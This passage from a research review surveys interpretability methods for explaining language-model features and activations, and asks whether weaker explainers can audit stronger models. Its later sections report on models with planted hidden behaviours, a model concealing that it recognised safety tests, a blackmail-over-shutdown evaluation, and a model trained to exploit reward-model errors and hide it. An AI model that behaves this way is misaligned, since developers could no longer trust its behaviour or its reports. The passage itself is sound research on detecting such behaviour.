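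Testing only the input or output end of a feature would often miss part of its meaning. Among 215 features with reliable descriptions of both ends, 71% had different meanings at each end. For example, one feature was active on "tourism" and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

Two parts of DAFI might help a weaker explainer. One is a program that puts every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The …" and records which ones activate the feature. When this program replaced passages from a corpus, the final input score fell by only three points, to 88.5%. However, testing single tokens can't show that a feature responds to something longer, such as an invalid proof. The other part is a set of notes that the agent writes about successful revisions. As notes from 120 features accumulated, the share of new features that passed all three tests rose from 58% to 92%,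 and the notes also helped with another subject model, Qwen3-1.7B. A weaker explainer might be able to use notes written by a stronger one, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Problems with known answers

These experiments can show that an explanation is wrong, but they don't provide the correct one to compare it with. When the correct explanation is known, the judge only has to compare two descriptions and doesn't need to apply either to difficult texts.

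Published analyses by human researchers are one possible source of answers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain components of six published circuits in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. Its explanations were competitive with the human ones, but no better overall than those Opus wrote in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results. Letting an agent design its own experiments therefore does not always help as much as it did in SAGE.

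Haklay and colleagues also found reasons to distrust the comparison. Opus seemed to have memorised the published findings for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the human answers were doubtful too. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues propose instead checking whether components that supposedly do the same job are interchangeable in the subject, which requires no human answer.

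In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions themselves to avoid using published answers. Some are numerical formulas or operations on strings. Others imitate neurons, for example by returning a high value for words about road transport, or by mapping countries to their capitals except in one region. For these word-based functions, the language model Vicuna-13B produces outputs by following a written instruction. The explainer sees only the inputs and outputs.

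The table shows success rates for functions that respond to a concept. An evaluator had to use the explanation to pick the right example out of three, so guessing gives 0.33.

| Explainer | Given examples only | Own experiments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

The explainer's capability made a much larger difference here than in the 2024 comparison on Gemma 2 9B. The weaker explainers had trouble running experiments at all. The Llama models often invented a function's output instead of calling the function, and an invented output can't test an explanation. The GPT models tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function for arachnids. When GPT-3.5 received examples first, it almost matched GPT-4. Good evidence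 can therefore make up for a weaker explainer, as long as the explainer can run experiments properly.

The researchers also used known answers to train a small evaluator, a copy of Vicuna-13B, which then matched true descriptions to examples more accurately than GPT-4 did. A developer could probably train a small scorer the same way for concepts with known answers.

FIND does not test the capability gap, even though Llama 2 13B is about the same size as Vicuna-13B. Vicuna follows a simple instruction, and a more capable model following the same instruction would give the explainer much the same problem.

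### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also train a known behaviour into a language model and ask an auditor to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as sycophancy or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models do not admit to their behaviour when asked. An investigating agent had more success when the researchers had trained in the behaviour with synthetic documents rather than demonstrations, and less success when they had trained the model more effectively not to confess.

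In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They planted three harmless behaviours in models of about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training until the models showed a given behaviour about equally often. They also made 96 models by training models without the behaviour on the outputs of models that had it.

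The results depended heavily on the method. A language model trained to answer questions about activations helped an investigator identify the behaviour 41% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16% of the time in those trained on another model's outputs. The figure was 11% when the researchers had built the behaviour into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

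No simple correction will fix this, because the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the base model and the interpretability technique. The differences are probably not just random variation, because repeating the training for one behaviour with the data in a different order had little effect. If a developer compared a small and a large model whose behaviours had been planted in different ways, it could easily mistake the effect of the training method for a capability gap.

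### A grid for testing the capability gap

A direct test would use four explainers, four scorers and four subjects of increasing capability. Each explainer would explain the same features in every subject, and each scorer would grade all the explanations. Researchers could create features with known answers by training a chosen direction in each subject to activate on a chosen kind of text. They would need to use several training methods and make the direction activate equally reliably in subjects of every size, because a planted feature may be easier or harder to explain than a natural one.

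Some of the planted concepts should be ones that every model has learned, and others should be ones that only the larger models have learned, such as types of organic reaction that the smaller models cannot tell apart in a written test. A weak explainer that fails on both kinds probably lacks skill at the task, while one that fails only on the second kind lacks knowledge of those concepts.

A simple model of the results is:

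share of correct explanations = a + b × E − c × S

E is the explainer's capability and S is the subject's, both measured on the same scale. If c is zero, explainers need only a fixed level of capability. If c equals b, only the gap between E and S matters, so improving both models equally changes nothing. If c is larger than b, explanations get worse even when the explainer improves as fast as the subject. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since a share cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1.

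The scorers need a separate test. Each scorer would grade the known answer and a false explanation that is slightly too broad. The researchers would then count how often it graded the known answer higher. This measures the scorer's gap without involving an explainer.

With 100 features per cell and about half the explanations correct, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to detect a 10-point effect reliably. With 400 features per cell, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, but the full grid would then require 6,400 explanations and 25,600 gradings.

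Published studies fill only parts of such a grid:

| Study | Explainers | Subjects | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL | No |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Four models, up to 8B | No |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5 | 2B, 4B and 20B | No |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7B and 2B | No |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini | 160M and 8B | No |
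| Haklay and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B | Published analyses |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Four, from Llama 2 13B to GPT-4 | Programs and an instructed 13B model | Yes |

FIND varies the explainer and has known answers, but its functions do not become harder as a subject model improves. SAGE varies the subject but uses one explainer, which is stronger than all three subjects. In the massive-activations study, switching between Qwen and Mistral changed the explainer and the scorer together. None of these studies tests a clearly weaker explainer on a stronger subject with known answers. Researchers could start running such tests with openly available models, for example by having explainers of 1 and 8 billion parameters describe features planted in a 70-billion-parameter subject.

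## Explainers trained to read another model's activations

The explainers in the previous sections worked from evidence about a feature, such as passages, lists of tokens or the results of experiments. Researchers can also give an explainer the activation vector and train it to describe what the vector encodes. This removes the need to find passages that activate a rare feature. But another model computed the vector, so the same numbers may represent something different, or nothing, inside the explainer.

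### Inserting an activation as if it were a token

A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer processes it. To make a model read an activation, researchers write a prompt with a placeholder, such as "What does ▢ mean at layer 12?", and replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation vector. The model then processes the vector as it would an unfamiliar word.

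Early versions of this idea involved no training. SelfIE, which Chen, Vondrick and Mao published in 2024, puts a model's activation back into the same model and prompts it to interpret the activation. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a more general framework in which the activation can also go into a different model. According to *Superscopes* (2025), the framework allows a mapping function to convert the vector before it is inserted.

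The first cross-model results, in *Patchscopes*, came from the favourable case, in which a stronger model reads a weaker one. The experiments followed the suggestion of Bills and colleagues that a more expressive model might explain better, and moved activations from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family. This generally made it easier to tell which person, place or thing the smaller model was processing. The Pythia models were an exception, because the smaller one performed better than the larger one to begin with.

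Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added training. They took SAE features that already had a written label, inserted each feature's direction v into the explainer, and trained the explainer to produce the label. If the explainer's vectors have a different length from the subject's, a matrix Π first converts v to the right length. The training minimises:

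loss = −log p(label | Πv, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the layer that the feature comes from, and the loss falls as the explainer gives the correct label a higher probability. The matrix, called a linear projection, is learned along with the explainer's weights, and each layer of the subject has its own. Llama 3.1 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and Llama 3.1 70B uses 8,192, so each layer's projection from the smaller model to the larger has about 34 million entries.

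### A much larger explainer did worse

Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the subject model. Its SAEs have about 131,000 features per layer, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of machine-written feature descriptions. They held back 1,550 features for testing and had GPT-4.1-mini judge how closely each new description matched the label, reporting the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

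They also tested the explainers on full activations, which mix many features and were not in any explainer's training data. These activations have no labels, so the measure is the simulation score, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | SAE features, judge score | Full activations, simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
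| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |

The 70B model is far more capable than the subject, yet it explained the subject's features less well than the subject did. Its two rows differ in how the researchers initialized the projection Π. In one, they started with random values. In the other, they first trained Π on ordinary web text to map the subject's activation for a token close to the 70B model's own activation for that token. This initial training closed about 83% of the gap to the subject on SAE features and 57% on full activations.

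On full activations, Qwen3-8B and the 70B model with a random projection did worse than two very simple methods: SelfIE, which uses no training, and nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar feature in the training set.

The judge's scores are a rough measure of description quality. When a person and the judge compared 100 pairs of descriptions, they preferred the same one in 64 pairs and opposite ones in three. In the other 33, one of them rated the pair a tie. The researchers also read 100 descriptions that had received the lowest score, and attributed only about 28% of these failures to the explainer's own mistakes and a larger share to faulty labels. By simulation score, the trained Llama explainer did better than the labels it was trained on. These problems affect every explainer in the table, so they probably don't account for the ranking.

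Li and colleagues think the ranking follows how similar the explainer's activations are to the subject's. Llama 3 8B, which has the same architecture and very similar training, explained the subject about as well as the subject explained itself. Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was a few points behind. The researchers also measured the correlation between where the subject's features were active in the subject and where they were active in each explainer. It was 94% for Llama 3 8B, 89% for the instruction-trained version, 54% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection, and about zero for Qwen3-8B.

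Two networks can represent the same concepts along different directions, so comparing their activations without a conversion gives a similarity near zero whether or not they share concepts. The figure for Qwen therefore doesn't show that the two models have different concepts. Cheng and colleagues found that a rotation is enough to make one model's activation for "France" partly usable in another. Qwen3-8B started from a random projection, and nobody knows how much a pre-trained one would have helped. The 70B model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers only had the resources to train a small set of added weights (LoRA), while they trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B.

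The results therefore show that using a larger explainer does little to make up for a poor conversion between models. They provide little evidence about explainers weaker than their subject, because none of the five explainers in the main test was much weaker than Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues did not report the reverse experiment, in which the 8B model would explain the 70B one, and which would have required labelled features from the 70B model. They list the effects of the explainer's capacity and the subject's complexity as open questions.

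An appendix with Gemma 2 9B as the subject complicates the role of similarity:

| Explainer of Gemma 2 9B | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B (the subject itself) | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, same layer | 33.1 |
| SelfIE, best of five attempts | 24.1 |

The instruction-trained version beat the subject by almost 14 points, although no model can match the subject's activations better than the subject itself. Li and colleagues suggest that the skills it gained from instruction training outweighed the loss of similarity. Capability seems to matter once the explainer can read the vectors. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly smaller model from another family, hardly did better than copying the label of the nearest feature.

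### Fewer labels, larger differences

Labels are expensive, and a new frontier model may have few good ones. Li and colleagues repeated the training with 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set. On full activations, the Llama explainer reached 89% of its final score, while Qwen3-8B reached 46%. Given the final scores above, these percentages correspond to scores of roughly 44 for Llama and 10 for Qwen.

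An explainer from another family has to spend part of its training learning the conversion, so it needs more labels than the subject would as its own explainer. This is a problem for a developer who wants to use an older, trusted model as the explainer, especially for specialist features, where labels will be scarce if experts have to write them. Pre-training the projection may be the easiest way to reduce this disadvantage, because it needs no labels, only text that both models can process.

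### Predicting what an intervention will do

Two other tasks in the same study come closer to testing a weaker explainer, because they also use Qwen3-8B as the subject. Qwen3-8B is newer than Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama.

In the activation-patching task, the subject reads a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. The researchers replace the subject's activations at one token, across a block of layers, with those from a prompt about Rome. The explainer receives the text, the location and the inserted vector, and predicts whether the subject's answer changes and, if so, what it becomes. In the input-ablation task, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the subject would answer without the hint. The table gives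 the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

| Subject | Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each subject model was the best explainer of its own activations. Without training, neither model was right more than 9% of the time on either task.

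On the hint task, using Llama instead of Qwen to explain Qwen lowered the score by 25 points, while using Qwen instead of Llama to explain Llama lowered it by only 7. On patching, the drops were 10 and 7 points. These results are weak evidence that a stronger subject is harder for a different model to explain, because the hints were worded differently for the two subjects and Qwen's high score when explaining itself left more room for a drop.

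Reading activations doesn't explain the whole advantage. The hint task involves only text. In the patching task, the researchers also trained explainers without the inserted vector. Qwen explaining itself still got 59.9% right, more than Llama got when explaining Qwen with the vector. Llama explaining itself got 45.2%, more than Qwen got when explaining Llama with the vector. A model trained on examples of its own behaviour can apparently guess well by drawing on how it would answer the question itself. A weaker explainer can't do this when the subject knows an answer that the explainer doesn't.

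### Privileged access

Li and colleagues' main idea, the privileged access hypothesis, is that a model can be trained to explain its own internal computations more accurately than other models can be trained to explain them. The usual test is to train two explainers, a copy of the subject and a different model, on the same data about the subject. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that explainers that start as copies of the subject usually work better.

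A copy of the subject might explain the subject's activations better than a different model would for two reasons. One possible reason is that the copy already uses the subject's coordinates. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model works in its own representational space by construction, while any other model needs extra alignment, so the advantage results from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection. The other possible reason is that the copy has the same knowledge and tendencies as the subject.

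A developer with a weaker explainer needs to know whether the advantage comes mainly from coordinates or from knowledge. A good projection can replace an advantage in coordinates, so that the weaker explainer loses little, but it can't replace knowledge. The 70B results support the coordinates explanation, at least for features that a more capable model can also understand, while the patching results without the vector support knowledge or habits.

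Studies that don't use activations disagree about whether models have privileged access to themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to judge claims about how each of them would behave. It found no evidence of privileged access, because each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own written explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other model families, even when the other models were stronger. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model explained itself better than a closely related external explainer did, a result that is harder to attribute to differences in coordinates.

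All these models had similar knowledge of the questions they were asked. A test relevant to the capability gap would ask about behaviour that depends on something only the subject has learned.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer free-form questions about a subject model's activations, such as whether the subject has a hidden goal. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training on about a million examples, which took only 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, though on different types of chip. The training questions cover hidden instructions and simple classifications, and the oracle is also trained to predict the words before and after the point where the activation was recorded.

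*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) gives the formula for inserting an activation. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early stage of processing each placeholder's vector r becomes:

r′ = r + s × ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

The subject's activation is h, the bars stand for the length of a vector, and s sets the strength. The formula keeps only the direction of h and rescales it to the length of r, so that the oracle receives numbers in its normal range. It can omit a projection because the oracle and the subject are the same chat model, with different LoRA weights added to each.

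The original oracles were never weaker than their subjects, because each one read activations from the model it was built from or from further-trained versions of that model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), a related method that first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, also gives its explainer the same architecture as the subject. A developer can always build such an oracle for its newest model, but the developer is then relying on a copy of the model it wanted to check.

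Even with matching models, it is hard to know what an oracle has read from the activations. Much of its training consists of recovering nearby text, and it can then answer many questions from that text, which researchers call text inversion. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* points out that when an oracle correctly reports that the subject is uncertain about a step involving modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from the surrounding text. In that case, a model that read the text would do just as well.

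*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tasks where text inversion can't help, and the oracles were at or near chance on all of them:

- Predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the subject had written any of it. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- Telling whether a chain of reasoning had been bent to suit the user's preference, when the text never mentioned the user.
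- Saying what confused the subject about a logic puzzle with a key fact missing.

When the researchers asked the oracle about topics censored in Chinese models, its answers drew mostly on its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improvements including activations from more layers and positions, a stronger signal, and text written by the subject. The paper predicts that the largest gains will come from a better basic training task.

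Text inversion is a particular problem when the explainer is weaker than the subject. Suppose the subject has a feature for an invalid step in a proof. An oracle that recovers the proof from the activation must still find the invalid step itself, and a weak oracle may not be able to. The subject's activations may already encode that the step is invalid, but training an oracle to recover text does not specifically train it to read that information.

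### Small explainers reading larger models

In 2026 researchers began testing smaller models as explainers of larger models' activations, mostly to save money. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) introduces an explainer that can read several subjects through interchangeable adapters. An adapter does the job of a projection but is more flexible, turning one activation into a series of token-like vectors. The adapter first learns to help the explainer reconstruct the text that produced the activation. The adapter and explainer then train together on about 950,000 questions and answers, such as what profession a person in the text had.

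The researchers compared the explainer's answers with reference answers. The table uses BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning.

| Explainer | Subject | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.355 |
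| Qwen3-4B | Yi-1.5-34B | 0.377 |

A 4-billion-parameter explainer scored only slightly lower than the subject reading its own activations, and it scored no lower on a 34-billion-parameter subject than on an 8-billion one. Qwen3-14B read Llama's activations slightly better than Llama did, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite with a larger explainer. The adapter's long first stage of training probably explains part of the difference, since it serves much the same purpose as a pre-trained projection. An activation oracle built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.362 on the same questions, lower than the 4B explainer from another model family.

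These are the most encouraging results so far for weaker explainers, but the task is easy for them. The texts were at most 64 tokens long, and every question had an answer in the text. An explainer that recovers a sentence about a physicist can answer that the person was a physicist, however capable the subject model was. Yi-1.5-34B is also older than Qwen3-4B, so the capability gap is smaller than their sizes suggest and may not exist.

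In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tested more directly whether a small explainer can pick up anything specific to a larger subject. He used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this design. Vitenko trained the autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B, then applied it unchanged to two larger Qwen3 models, using one linear map to convert their activations to the small model's coordinates and another to convert the result back.

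The rebuilt version captured 63% of the variation on Qwen3-1.7B's own activations, 33% on the 8-billion-parameter model's, and 39% on the 30-billion-parameter model's. Vitenko attributes most of the loss to the text stage. But the maps alone, without text in between, captured 58% and 69% on the two larger models, so by simple subtraction the maps lost at least as much as the text stage did.

He also looked at about 964 places in each larger model's reasoning where it and Qwen3-1.7B had processed the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next, for example with "Wait". If the explanations captured what was specific to the larger model, they should have mentioned doubt more for whichever model was more likely to express it. They did, but the correlation was only between 0.09 and 0.19 for the 8B model and between 0.07 and 0.12 for the 30B model, depending on how he scored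 doubt. The explanations mostly described the text both models had processed.

The autoencoder's training data may have contributed as well as the capability gap. The autoencoder was trained on web pages and chats, and on reasoning text it captured only 30% of the variation even in Qwen3-1.7B's own activations. One trained on reasoning text might have detected more of the difference.

### What a linear map throws away

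The way researchers fit such a map suggests another reason for the weak result. They run the same text through both models and choose the map M that minimises the average of:

‖h_explainer − M × h_subject‖²

The map learns to predict what the explainer would have computed itself, which is the wrong target when the subject has concepts that the explainer lacks.

Suppose the subject's activation has two entries, one for "this is a proof" and one for "this step is invalid", while the explainer has only the entry for proofs. A valid proof gives the subject (5, 0) and an invalid one (5, 3), but the explainer computes 5 for both. The best map from the subject's activations to the explainer's copies the first entry and ignores the second, because the second doesn't help to predict the explainer's activation. Both proofs then have the same converted activation, so the explainer can't tell them apart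 from it, however skilled it is.

Li and colleagues' pre-trained projection has the same objective. It probably did little harm with a 70B explainer and an 8B subject, because the larger model is likely to have most of the smaller one's concepts. If the subject were the more capable model, the projection could remove the features that a developer most wants explained. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) presents a more flexible map, which matches the layers of two models separately for each input, and suggests using such maps to transfer interpretability tools to a successor model. The added flexibility doesn't solve the problem as long as the map's target is the weaker model's activations.

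A projection trained on descriptions doesn't have this limit. If the labels distinguish valid from invalid proofs, training favors a projection that keeps the second entry, and the explainer can learn to output "invalid step" when it receives a 3. It could do this even if it couldn't find an invalid step in a proof itself, because the subject has already detected it. Training still requires labels, though, and the ordinary pipeline may not produce them for a concept that only the subject has.

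## Subject models that explain themselves

A developer can avoid both labels and a conversion between two models by training copies of the subject itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic did this in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the design that Vitenko applied to the Qwen3 models.

### Two copies and a rebuilding error

An NLA needs three copies of the subject model. One stays frozen and supplies the activations. Another, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The last copy, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training minimises:

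loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the explanation the verbaliser writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's version of h. All activations come from the same layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the subject model, and are scaled to length 1. The reconstructor keeps only the subject's layers up to that point and adds a learned map after them.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a small error more likely.

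To report results, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7, where 1 would mean a perfect reconstruction.

In this design, the explainer and the reconstructor, which does the scorer's job, both start as copies of the subject, so neither has a capability gap with it. If the subject has a concept of an invalid proof step, both copies start with that concept too. They also share the subject's coordinates, which is one likely source of privileged access.

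### An older model wrote the first examples

Untrained copies failed at the task, and the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation from a later layer as if it were a token. The researchers therefore began with a warm start on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and asked Opus 4.5 to summarise the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser then learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

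After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8, and it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

The three subjects were Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, all with the same training data. Opus 4.5 therefore wrote the first examples for its successor. It was given only the texts, so its summaries could not include anything Opus 4.6 had computed that Opus 4.5 had not also inferred. Reinforcement learning can overcome this limit because it rewards any wording that improves the reconstruction.

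The verbalisers kept the style of Opus 4.5's summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, throughout training. Opus 4.5 had also been instructed to focus on what the language model must be "thinking about", so an NLA explanation may read like a report of thoughts partly because the example summaries did. The tone is therefore not evidence that the model is observing itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

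### What the explanations recovered

The researchers tested the explanations on five kinds of information that they expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation when the text gives hints about it. For all three subjects, the explanations became more informative as the rebuilding improved. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

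The NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tests, although it explained the smallest fraction of variance. Perhaps the activations of a more capable model contain more information than 500 tokens can convey. But the researchers chose a different training budget for each model, so the comparison can't show an effect of capability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that the explanations carry information about the text, but not that they reveal anything hidden.

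Better evidence came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian answer, the user had mentioned vodka, but the NLA explanations already referred to Russian before that word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted how often the explanations named each language in five conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Each time, the language of the answer appeared long before the answer began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

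This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Anyone with access to the data can confirm that they exist without trusting the NLA, but finding them does not prove that every explanation that led to the search was accurate.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question, and it influenced the answer more than the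 tool's result did.

### Steering with an edited explanation

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test an explanation by intervention. A researcher changes the wording, rebuilds an activation from each version, and takes the difference:

Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

The researcher then adds this direction to the subject's activation at one token:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

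The number α sets the strength. If the explanation describes something the subject uses, its output should change in the way the edit implies.

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers then edited the explanation, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. When the edit was applied strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

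The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", which may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had planned its rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, it gave odd numbers more often. A random direction of the same kind had less effect. The edit did not include any particular answer, so it seems to have changed something the model used to choose one. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

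### When a model recognises a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. If the model recognises a test, it may behave better than usual. Developers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but it may do so without mentioning it there.

One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Opus 4.6 declined, and in one transcript it expressed no suspicion of a test in its reasoning. The NLA explanations for the same transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

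Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the conditions and checked whether their measurement changed as expected. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if a language model grader found a reference to testing in any of them. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

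In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware. In seven of those ten, the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the share of test-aware transcripts was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations with users. When the researchers steered the model towards or away from recognising tests, the measurement rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations tested. When they made prompts more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations tested, though some differences were small enough to be chance.

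The percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. Suppose that one explanation in a thousand mentions a test, independently of the others. The share of transcripts that count as test-aware is then:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% with 50 tokens

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39% with 500 tokens

A figure of 26% therefore doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 26% of the time. Comparing evaluations is more useful, as long as each samples the same number of tokens.

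The NLA also missed cases in the blackmail evaluation, where the model wrote openly about a possible test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. The randomly chosen tokens were seldom near those statements, but even explanations for the neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. A developer can't conclude from a low reading that the model has not recognised the test.

### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

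The researchers also gave NLAs to an auditing agent in a test where the known answer was a behaviour planted in the subject. The subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 errors in the reward models that developers use to grade answers. Further training taught the subject to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models prefer this.

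The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the subject and use various tools. It succeeded if its report established that the subject knew about these errors as a documented phenomenon; finding the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic reports that with an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of runs. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools such as SAEs.

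The success rate is still low. If each run independently succeeded 13% of the time, ten runs would have about a 75% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The developer would then have to recognise the correct report among eight or nine wrong ones. The NLA also helped the auditor find the motive that connects the odd behaviours, but not many more of the behaviours themselves.

Several details of the design helped the NLA. Earlier research had shown which layer contained features for reward-model errors, and the researchers trained the NLA there. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual behaviours but not the motive. A developer with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the subject's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. The NLA raised the auditor's success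 rate when the auditor could search the data from every stage of training, but it added nothing when the auditor could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented study and where searching worked well on its own.

The verbaliser started as a copy of the trained subject, so it had the invented study in its own weights. Its mention of the study may have come partly from those weights instead of the activation. This makes little difference to an auditor, who can use the tip either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether an explanation is true of a particular activation. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to distinguish the two sources, because any mention of the study could not have come from those activations.

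### Why a well-rebuilt activation can have a false explanation

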